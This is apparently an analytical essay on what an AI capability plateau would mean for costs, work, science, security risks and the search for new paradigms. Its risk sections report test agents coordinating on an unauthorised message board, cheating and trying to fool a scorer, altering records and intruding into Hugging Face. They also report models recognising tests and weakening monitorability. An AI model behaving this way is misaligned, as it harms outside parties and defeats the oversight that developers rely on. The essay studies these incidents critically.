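Nesov explains the uneven profile with psychology's distinction between crystallised intelligence, which is what a person has learned to do, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to work things out in an unfamiliar situation. In his account, pretraining gives a model enormous knowledge but only weak fluid intelligence. Training on tasks whose answers can be checked then makes it quick and resourceful within the subjects it practises. A model that has practised thousands of kinds of programming problem can handle a new one very well, and Nesov regards this as real intelligence. But on problems far enough from anything it has practised, the model falls back to the weak fluid intelligence it got from pretraining.

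People have more general ability than these models to draw on when they lack specific knowledge. A good accountant who joins a shipping company knows nothing about shipping at first, but she asks sensible questions from her first day. A model may know far more about shipping than she does and still handle an unusual situation worse.

On this view, automated researchers would widen the range of subjects in which models are quick during a plateau, while larger pretraining runs would slowly improve their abilities in other subjects. Whether this produced general intelligence would depend on how well models could combine their separate skills, or train themselves on a new subject as soon as they encountered it. If they could do neither, Nesov thinks it could take 10 to 20 years to reach AI that can run a whole civilisation.

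One critic replied that Nesov underrates both stages of training. The critic argued that pretraining supplies the pieces of intelligence, and reinforcement learning teaches general habits for using them, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking one's own work. These habits matter most on long tasks. Raising a model's accuracy from 95% to 99% per step lifts its success rate from 77% to 95% on a five-step task, but from 8% to 61% on a fifty-step task. A model that had mainly become more careful could therefore seem to have become much better at unfamiliar work.

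Some recent results challenge Nesov's view. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games with no instructions, so players must work out the rules and goal by experiment. Latent Space reports that Astra scored 99.9% on it, so it is too simple to say that current models can't cope with novelty. But the games are short and give quick feedback, and a company can train its model on thousands of similar ones. The accountant gets much slower and vaguer feedback in her first month in shipping.

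### What would keep changing

The cost of using AI could fall steeply even if its general ability stopped improving. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

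That rate would probably slow at a plateau. When models first reach a given level of performance, its cost falls 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is down to 4.7-fold. The 13-fold average therefore depends on models continuing to reach new levels, which they would stop doing at a plateau. Roodman and Bye suggest that the early drop may come partly from competition, as companies lose the premium they could charge when only they offered a certain ability. Automated researchers might keep costs falling quickly for longer, since efficiency is easy to measure. Once they had used up the software savings, costs would fall only as hardware got cheaper, which is about 1.4-fold a year on Nesov's figures.

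The rate at which costs fall makes a large difference. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of complete physics research tasks, Astra on its highest setting averaged 1.7 hours and about $27 per task. After three years, the same task would cost about a cent if costs fell 13-fold a year, 26 cents at 4.7-fold and $10 at 1.4-fold. Prices for customers might fall by less, because investors currently cover some AI companies' losses and might not do so for a company whose models had stopped improving.

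When work can't be checked automatically, people's time soon becomes the main expense. If an AI does a task for $27 and someone who costs $100 an hour spends an hour reviewing it, the total is $127. Making the AI a hundred times cheaper lowers the total only to about $100.

The number of copies would also grow. Epoch AI's upper estimate is that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. The AI computing capacity that companies install each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's November newsletter. More efficient software also lets each chip run more copies.

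Extra copies help most where results are easy to check. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, and 500 copies try it independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%, and a proof checker could then pick out the correct answer. Without a check, the company would expect about five correct answers among the 500 but have no easy way to find them. More copies would therefore make the systems' abilities even more uneven across tasks.

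Better tools around the model could make up for some of its weaknesses by storing notes between sessions, running tests, searching company records or having a second copy of the model review the first one's work. Chandra and colleagues used ordinary consumer software to run their agents and note that specialised tools have already had success in mathematics. Models are also learning to operate the programs that offices already use. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

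Developers could keep adding trained skills one at a time. To outsiders, steady additions could look much like growing general intelligence, unless someone tracked how much training each new skill took.

Most organisations would still be learning to use the AI they already had. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, expects AI to spread slowly, with a long tail of tasks it doesn't do well, because employers define jobs around what a person can do and AI has a very different mix of abilities. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* describes research that found AI improving across many workplace tasks rather than in sudden shocks, which gives companies and workers some time to prepare.

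### A low plateau and a high one

At a low plateau, general ability would stop close to its late-2026 level. At a high plateau, AI would be superhuman at nearly all work that can be checked but still do badly at much of the rest. A plateau as low as today's level looks unlikely given the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic, because progress would have to stop almost at once.

Results on freelance projects suggest what a low plateau would mean for jobs. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI does a real paid project at least as well as a professional did, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. It has 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, and people judge the results. When the index began, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*,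 and The Decoder gives a later figure of 16.1%. Newer models would probably do better, but if AI levelled off near that rate, most clients would still need to hire somebody.

Partial automation can still change how many people a firm employs. If AI reliably does the work that filled 60% of the hours in an office of ten people, four people can now produce the same output. If the service becomes cheaper and customers want two and a half times as much of it, all ten keep their jobs, with different duties. If demand hardly changes, six are no longer needed. At a low plateau, these changes could continue for years, one occupation after another, even though the models had stopped improving.

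A high plateau would be much more disruptive. Lambert summarises forecasts by three AI researchers who expect AI that can do a month of ordinary white-collar work within roughly one to three years, in some cases with uneven abilities at first. They expect AI to surpass the top experts in all computer-based work in three to ten years. A high plateau could fall between those two levels of ability. Most programming, bookkeeping and routine engineering design would need few people. Firms would also have a strong reason to reorganise other work so that software could check it. An insurer, for example, might rewrite its policies until a program could settle most claims.

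People would still decide what to make, win clients' trust and take responsibility when something goes wrong, but it is less clear how they would learn to do this. Chandra and colleagues point out that, until recently, some of their 50 problems would have made good first projects for young physicists, who could learn the field while getting an original result. Now a supervisor can buy the result for a few dollars. Law firms and engineering companies would face the same difficulty because they also train juniors on routine work.

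In science, a low plateau would give every researcher a fast and knowledgeable assistant that needs direction. Lambert expects the cycle of designing and testing experiments to become ten times faster in the near future, but he doesn't expect the same speedup in forming hypotheses and intuitions. He thinks people's understanding will become the main bottleneck. The Riemann proof, for example, first appeared as 17 million lines of code with no conventional paper. A later version is about 76,000 lines long, but mathematicians are still working out readable explanations.

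At a high plateau, a mathematician who could state a question precisely could expect an answer, often within a day. Ord thinks that theorem proving within any one field runs into diminishing returns after a few decades, and that new fields renew the supply of accessible results. Automation might find most of the accessible results in many fields within a few years. The pace of mathematics would then depend on how quickly people could open new fields. That would become easier if they could find out in an afternoon whether a new set of definitions was fruitful.

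Sciences that depend on physical experiments would gain less. A model could propose a million proteins overnight, but a laboratory that can test 300 a month would still test 300, and a drug trial would take just as long to show whether patients improve. The gain would come from choosing better proteins to test, so it would depend on how well models could predict test results from existing data.

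## Which dangers remain without general intelligence?

Many of the dangers people associate with superintelligence require only a few strong skills, which a system could have even if progress levels off before general intelligence. Other dangers depend on how many copies are running, how well people can monitor them and who owns them, all of which could keep changing for years after general ability stops improving.

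### Breaking into computers

Hacking doesn't require general intelligence. Its results are easy to check, so it should be among AI's strongest skills at a plateau, and it could keep improving after broader abilities level off.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It considered the model's hacking ability so dangerous that it gave access only to selected organisations, which used the model to secure their software. Sceptics suspected the company of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw in a program and writing an exploit (code that uses the flaw to do something the program's owner forbids).

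There was strong evidence of a jump in exploit writing. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months). In one simulated network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could do much against well-defended systems.

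It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded more than three and a half times as many serious flaws as in a typical month of 2025. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, though the maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners.

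The curl result suggests how defenders could benefit if abilities stopped improving. At present, each new generation of models may find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders have to search all their code again before attackers do. Suppose a program contains 200 flaws that the best models can find, and each search uncovers 30% of those not yet found. After ten searches, about six would remain. At a plateau, there would be no stronger model to find more. New code would bring new flaws, but its developers could search it before anyone else saw it.

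Even if defenders find a software flaw before attackers do, users remain vulnerable until they install the fix. Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw, and a model that writes exploits quickly shortens the time between the fix and the first attack. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to install fixes much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

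A long plateau would probably help organisations that can search their own code repeatedly and update their systems within hours. It would do much less for a hospital with old equipment that nobody maintains. Flaws in that equipment might go unfixed for years while becoming easier to find and exploit. The worst period for most software would probably be the first year or two after strong hacking models became widely available, before defenders had worked through the backlog of existing flaws.

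### Biological weapons

A computer can check whether a model answers a virology question correctly, or whether a designed protein should fold as intended according to prediction software, but not whether an organism will grow, spread or make people ill. An automated research loop could therefore give models excellent biological knowledge and planning skills long before they could reliably produce something that works.

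Evidence from 2025 fits this division. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found that models' knowledge of chemistry and biology was well beyond PhD level. It also found that agents with search and other software were becoming more useful for parts of biological design and could sometimes automate those parts.

Knowledge of this kind does not easily turn a beginner into a competent biologist. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks relevant to work with viruses. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five separate tasks, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.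 Models have also improved a great deal since then.

Trained people with a laboratory are a greater concern. OpenAI's protein work in November 2026 shows how much a competent team can gain when a model proposes designs and people test them. A malicious team could use a model similarly, although its experiments would still limit its pace. This danger does not depend on general intelligence, because the team would supply the judgement and practical skill the model lacked.

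Rapid AI progress is especially dangerous in biology because defences are slower to deploy than attacks. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. A plateau would give governments time to build vaccine factories, stockpile protective equipment and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, none of which requires better AI.

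Repeated searches reduce the number of software flaws, but the biological threat doesn't shrink with time in the same way. Nobody can protect people against every possible disease, so a model that can help with a biological attack stays dangerous for as long as attackers can use it.

Developers try to prevent this by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by blocking suspicious conversations. These safeguards have improved. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still found a way around the rules of every system they tested. Blocking conversations also works only while the developer runs the model on its own servers.

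### When open-weight models catch up

Some developers publish the trained parameters of their models, called weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models. These open-weight models have usually been some months behind the best closed ones. If the leading companies stopped improving their models, an open-weight developer eight months behind would catch up in about eight months, provided it kept its pace. The capabilities of the best models would then be available outside the leading companies' control.

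This is already close in programming. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish its full weights by 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. Those figures came from Moonshot.

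Moonshot achieved this without a new kind of model. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that the model has the same base as its predecessor, K3, and differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes that training as reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, with much more computing power than before. Followers can copy this approach most easily where a machine can check the results, because they can then generate their own exercises. So open-weight models should catch up early in hacking. They might take much longer in work where the leaders have private data from customers, or if followers can't get enough chips.

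Moonshot deliberately limited the hacking ability of the released model. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and measured the effect with an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

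The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The rest of the improvement presumably came from general skill at programming and at persisting with long tasks, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model worse at its ordinary work. An attacker who finds the released version too limited can use DeepSeek's model, which scored higher on the same test.

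People can also train an open-weight model further. Someone with a good collection of hacking exercises could probably restore much of what Moonshot left out, at a small fraction of the original cost. Nobody can recall the weights once others have downloaded them. Removing dangerous material may work better in biology, where an attacker depends more on specialised facts and a model can't regain them by practising against an automatic check.

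The size of these models is a temporary obstacle to misuse. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. That is too much for a laptop but not for a rented server. During a plateau, more efficient software would probably let smaller models do the same work, making both misuse and legitimate use cheaper.

Open-weight models take time to catch up, though, and defenders can use that time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to software companies before comparable models were widely available, so that they could fix flaws first. If progress levelled off, defenders would have one last head start of this kind, until open-weight models caught up. After that, attackers would have models with the same general abilities as everyone else's.

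### Agents that go beyond their instructions

AI systems can also cause harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, joined them under contract.

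OpenAI placed about 1,200 agents in separate environments, where each was supposed to solve its task alone. One agent concluded it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up an unauthorised message board. Within hours, more than fifty others had posted there, and they soon had a general way to cheat. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

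The agents wrongly expected the automatic scorer to reject any answer that had obviously come from cheating, so they then spent days looking for ways to fool it and trying to alter records of their own actions. Some ended their runs to gather information for the rest. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often because they expected to learn how the scorer worked.

Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July, and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July.

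The incident did not require general intelligence. The agents had strong technical skills, great persistence and a way to divide up the work, and they pursued a high score, which their training had rewarded. Poor judgement made the incident worse, because better-informed agents would have had less reason to attack anyone. Systems at a plateau could likewise combine excellent technical skill with poor judgement for years.

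Other companies' models have done similar things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four cases of Claude models getting unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in security tests where Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate UK government test with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of the 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

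The four cases in 481 million transcripts don't measure how often an agent would misbehave given the chance, because most of the transcripts offered no such chance. Nine runs out of 43 is a much higher rate, but it comes from an unusually permissive test. The risk in everyday use depends largely on the access people give agents.

A plateau would let developers study one generation of models for years and repair its known faults. They can fix some causes quickly. For example, AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its security tests. But researchers told Axios that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Developers would keep training models on checkable tasks, which rewards an agent for cheating whenever the check misses it. Without better checks and training, this fault would persist in a growing number of agents during a plateau.

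### Oversight of systems that recognise tests

Developers and governments oversee AI systems by testing them before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Often one model monitors another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. AISI has tracked how well this works. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

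Developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points out, so they depend increasingly on oversight. A model's ability to recognise tests makes that oversight less reliable. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in actual use. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

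Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves. If a model suspected a test just as often during real work, it would have the same reason to behave well there. The most dangerous model would be one that could reliably tell tests from real work. To find out whether a model can do this, evaluators need to know how often it suspects a test in ordinary use.

Recognising a test doesn't take general intelligence either. Tests often contain clues, such as an invented company or an implausibly easy chance to steal a password. Practising on millions of artificial tasks gives a model a lot of experience of what such tasks look like, and an automated loop that writes its own training environments would give it even more.

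If a plateau kept the same models in service for years, evaluators would have a long record of how they behave in real work, which is better evidence than a test the models can recognise. At present, new models replace old ones before anyone has much of a record.

But people might get worse at using that evidence. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less AI research, they could lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. At a plateau, AI systems would already do all the routine research. After five years, a company might have few engineers who had ever debugged a large training run, and it would depend on AI systems to explain what other AI systems had done.

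### A low risk that depends on limited ability

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argued first that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. Whatever its aims, a model is much less dangerous if it can't carry out a long plan in secret.

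Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

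While models are improving quickly, a judgement that a model is safe because its abilities are limited can become outdated with the next release. A plateau would make such a judgement last longer, because the next model would be little better at secret plans than the current one. A plateau would also give developers time to build safeguards that work even if a model is misaligned.

The amount of harm also depends on how widely people use the models. Suppose an agent has a one in 100 million chance of causing a serious incident each day. A million agents would cause about one every hundred days. Two billion agents, close to Epoch AI's upper estimate of how many could soon exist, would cause about twenty a day, even if they were no more capable.

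Twenty serious incidents a day are not necessarily a catastrophe, but this calculation treats the agents as independent. Copies of the same model have the same faults, so many could fail at once in the same unusual situation. They could also work together, as they did against Hugging Face. The harm also depends on what the agents can access. An agent that can only draft emails has few ways to do serious harm, but the same agent could do a lot of damage if a bank let it move money without approval.

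The word "plateau" could also be falsely reassuring, because particular skills, such as hacking or avoiding detection, might keep improving with practice after general ability stopped improving. Anthropic's argument depends on those skills, so a company would have to keep testing them, and reassess the risk whenever it gave its agents much more access, even if it had not released a better model for years.

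After a long period without a disaster, companies would find it harder to justify requiring human approval for their AI agents' actions. Approval is slow and expensive, and managers would see reviewers reject very few actions. They might remove the requirement just as the agents were taking over more important work, which would leave the agents' limited ability as the main protection.

### Who owns the automated workforce

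Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power between states, companies or branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. Their main concern is an intelligence explosion, which could turn a modest lead into a decisive one within months. Rivals might even attack first to prevent that. A plateau makes a decisive lead less likely, because the leader stops advancing and others can catch up.

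As differences between models faded, a company's influence would depend more on how much computing power it owned. If two companies have the same model but one has twenty times as many chips, that company can run about twenty times as many agents. For work that a machine can check, it can try many more solutions and keep the best. It can also offer lower prices and buy more chips with the profits.

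Governments could use an automated workforce against their own citizens. Chan and colleagues note that automating important state functions could reduce the number of people who have to cooperate for someone to seize or keep power. A leader who wants to cancel an election, for example, needs officials, police officers and clerks, and many of them can refuse, delay or tell a journalist.

Much of the work of mass surveillance is routine enough for a system without general intelligence. Suppose a government wants to read every message sent by ten million people, who each send fifty a day. If an official can read 2,000 messages a day, the government needs 250,000 officials. If an AI model can read a message for a hundredth of a cent, the job costs $50,000 a day. The model would make mistakes, but a government trying to frighten its opponents might not care about a few thousand false accusations.

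This danger could grow throughout a plateau, as costs fell and governments automated more of their work. A leader would still need people to command soldiers and win over allies, so some old checks would remain. Those checks would weaken if software replaced officials who could refuse an illegal order.

The spread of open-weight models offers some protection because it stops a single company or government from being the only one with capable AI. Journalists, courts and opposition parties could use the same models to examine what officials were doing. But it also gives hackers and would-be biological attackers tools that nobody can take back. Restricting all capable open-weight models would reduce those risks but leave the best systems to a few companies and states. Moonshot's approach of removing a dangerous subject and publishing the rest partly avoids this concentration, though its own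 results show how much of a dangerous skill can remain.

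## Would automated researchers speed up or slow down the search for a new paradigm?

A plateau lasts until somebody finds a better way for machines to learn. Automated researchers would make much of that search cheaper, but they might help little with the hardest step. They could also delay the discovery for a while if companies moved people and chips to routine research that paid off sooner.

### Trying old ideas in bulk

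Researchers have published thousands of proposals for other ways of learning, but few have been seriously tested on modern hardware. Suppose a company picks 2,000 to test. If an engineer needs a week to get each one running, the coding alone would take about 40 years of work. AI agents could do it in days. Epoch AI gave each model in InnovationEval a budget of 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time. If each test used that much, at $2 an hour, all 2,000 would cost $12 million, compared with the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spends on computing in a quarter.

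Agents could also tune each candidate carefully. Engineers have spent years adjusting the Transformer, while a new method usually gets a few weeks of one student's time, so a comparison between them is seldom fair.

But this survey only tests ideas on small models. If an idea's benefit appears only in a run a thousand times larger, one test costs $6 million and testing the full set costs $12 billion. The company would then have to choose which ideas to test in large runs, and automated researchers have so far been poor at such choices.

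Automated coding would also let more people join the search. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, says the field now judges its best researchers by how well they make ideas run on complicated infrastructure. He expects AI to be superhuman at that engineering within a few years, which would make good ideas more valuable than good execution. A neuroscientist with an odd theory of learning could then test it without hiring a team. Lambert still doubts that easier experiments will make models "dramatically different in nature".

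John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, has a similar doubt about productivity. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked him and two other researchers what technical obstacle might prevent superintelligence by 2036. Schulman said that a model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times more productive, because the work stalls wherever the model's judgement is weak. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the company Baseten, thought the answer depended on how far today's recipe is from the best learner a chip could run. If the gap is large, automated researchers could perfect the recipe and still be far from that learner.

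### Are new paradigms made of old parts?

Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030, and thought AI that matched the best human AI researchers might be only months away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) attributes much of this change to AI's progress in mathematics, where it had solved hundreds of important problems, including a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

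Patel accepts Toby Ord's point that AI has shown little sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields, but replies that it solved the prize problem anyway. Mathematicians often value a new concept more than another settled conjecture because they want understanding, while AI companies want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone can explain why they work. Patel says deep learning has advanced for 15 years without much new theory. A system that keeps combining ideas from neighbouring fields and testing the results would therefore be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

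His example is the Transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that people could have invented it two years earlier. Well before the 2017 paper, many researchers knew about attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw on the relevant parts of a text. They had already seen that it could help networks train in parallel and carry information across long passages. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo similarly combined self-play, tree search and a type of network designed for images, and earlier game-playing programs had used all three.

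Such inventions look easier in hindsight than they were, since anyone who knows the answer can pick out the right ingredients. The Transformer came seven years after modern deep learning began in 2010, so finding it two years earlier would have been a modest gain, making the search 1.4 times as fast.

The history of belief propagation suggests larger savings are possible. This method calculates probabilities in a network of connected facts by passing messages between neighbours. Judea Pearl introduced it in 1982 as a general way to reason under uncertainty. It needed no powerful computer, and Robert Gallager had already published essentially the same method in 1962, as a way to correct errors in transmitted data. Radford Neal recognised the match in 1996, and he and David MacKay published the finding.

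An AI system that had read both literatures might have made that connection in an afternoon instead of 14 years after Pearl's work. It would have had more trouble replacing Pearl. Gallager accepted approximate answers but didn't see that his method applied to probability problems in general. Pearl saw this but at first insisted on exact answers, which limited him to networks without loops. The most useful version combined Gallager's approximation with Pearl's generality. In 1970, an AI system could have found Gallager's paper for anyone who described a similar problem, but someone first had to notice that many different problems had the same form.

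Patel's argument is persuasive about recombination, but it applies less well once a plateau has begun. If the next paradigm were an easy combination of known parts, automated researchers would probably have found it while improving the current one, and progress would not have levelled off. A plateau that lasted a year despite a thorough search would be evidence that the missing idea was harder to find than the Transformer.

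### How long is the usual wait?

Scott Alexander uses the dates of past breakthroughs to estimate the wait for a new paradigm. In an essay for Astral Codex Ten, he lists neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010 and the Transformer in 2017. He then adds the training of chatbots on human preferences in 2022 and written reasoning in 2024. On this list, paradigm changes are fairly frequent, and each keeps most of what came before.

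The gaps between changes after 1967 are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. They seem to shrink quickly, but the last two changes were much smaller than deep learning. Under the broad definition of a paradigm used here, both belong to the current recipe, so another change of that size might not end a plateau.

For larger changes, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In its usual form, if T years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting at least t more is

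T / (T + t)

The Transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a 50% chance of an equally important successor within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Deep learning was sixteen, which gives a 25% chance of something comparable within about five years. Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm can't assume it is far off.

The same formula also gives a 25% chance that the Transformer's successor takes more than 27 years. If breakthroughs instead arrive at random, averaging one every nine years, there is a 28% chance that the successor arrives within three years and a 5% chance that it takes more than 27. The two rules give similar probabilities for the near future but very different ones for the long run. Neither uses any information about what the missing idea might be.

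Alexander expects the actual wait to be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI will add many more. He also thinks frontier companies already have alternatives, and he expects a few months of confusion while they try them if scaling stops working. That estimate might be right if one of the alternatives works on roughly the first attempt. If the missing idea isn't among them, we can't use them to estimate how long the wait will be.

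### Does the search require the missing ability?

Patel (2025) argued nearly the opposite in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, less than a year before his November essay. The plan he considered was to train a superhuman AI researcher on checkable tasks and let a million copies work out how to learn robustly from experience. He compared this to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. He thought it very implausible that a system without a child's basic ability to learn would find an algorithm that people had been seeking for most of a century.

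At the time, he expected AGI within "the next decade or two" and thought human-level learning on the job could take another five to ten years. He also took companies' spending as evidence, since they were paying to train models on web browsers and spreadsheets, which would be a waste if they expected models to pick up such skills by themselves soon.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate about how soon AGI will arrive, one side takes a similar view. It argues that the key ability is originating ideas, and that current models lack it. If so, the search has a chicken-and-egg problem, because automating originality would itself take a lot of originality.

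A company could set up millions of agents as a research institute, with departments, seminars and a huge computing budget, and find that they improve scores on every benchmark they know about but propose only small variations on existing kinds of AI. One commentator who described such a future gave its more dramatic versions about a 5% chance. He put 80% on less dramatic outcomes, in which current methods either can't automate even routine AI research or reach a disappointing limit. METR's findings at Anthropic count against the first of these, since AI is already speeding up much of the routine work.

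Patel's earlier argument is too strong in one respect, because a designer doesn't need the ability it is trying to create. Aircraft engineers can't fly, but they can build aeroplanes because they can see whether a design stays in the air. An automated researcher that learns slowly might discover a fast-learning algorithm if it had a reliable way to recognise one.

In his later reply to critics, Patel suggests tests that don't depend on any particular paradigm. A researcher could measure how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a system trained only on centuries-old texts can work out general relativity. He also argues that a good learning method proves useful on problems far from those it was first applied to. For example, the Transformer's inventors wanted better machine translation, and the first reasoning models were trained on school mathematics and simple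 programs.

Cindy Wu, whose objection he was answering, thinks most of the work is defining a measure that AI can't game. This is a serious problem for a loop that runs without people. If a company rewarded models for mastering unfamiliar games quickly, they would soon become very good at it, but the company might learn little about how well they could train as nurses. The hidden tests in thousands of invented fields suggested earlier would help, but they are much more useful for identifying an algorithm that already works than for judging a partly developed idea.

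Originality is also probably a matter of degree. People have repeatedly said that models would never gain a particular ability, and then the next models gained it. AI might therefore help most with coding, somewhat less with combining known methods, and least with forming new concepts. If so, limited originality would reduce how much AI speeds up the search but not stop it.

### Ideas that fail their first test

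An automated loop relies on small trials, which work well for improving a mature method but can lead the loop to reject a better method that performs poorly at first.

Suppose the error of a mature method is C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing power relative to the smallest trial, and the error of a new method is 1.3 × C^(−0.08). The new method's error is 30% higher in the smallest trial but falls faster as computing power increases.

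| Computing power | Error of the mature method | Error of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

A loop that advances only the winners of the smallest trial to larger trials discards the new method, even though it is better. Even a trial 100 times as large gives the wrong result.

A more careful loop could compare rates of improvement. Between the first two trials, the mature method's error falls by 21% and the new method's by 31%, which would justify a larger run of the new one. But real results are noisy, so among thousands of candidates, some would improve quickly by chance and then stop, and the company would have to pay for large runs to find out which. The models in InnovationEval have already used random variation to make a weak method look good.

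Even a fair test can reject an idea that needs hardware that doesn't exist yet, as with the multi-layer perceptron. In an interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, discussed how it can take a century to confirm the value of a conceptual breakthrough. When confirmation takes that long, developers can't use it as a reward to train a model.

Past breakthroughs also give automated researchers very little to practice on, since Alexander lists only six in about seventy years. But AI companies have records of countless small changes to data, code and training settings. Patel supported a study by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating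 artificial examples. Patel takes this as good news for automation, since AI researchers can do such work without expertise in other fields. But an automated researcher that learned from this record would have far more practice at improving data than at inventing a new way to learn.

### Has success already narrowed the search?

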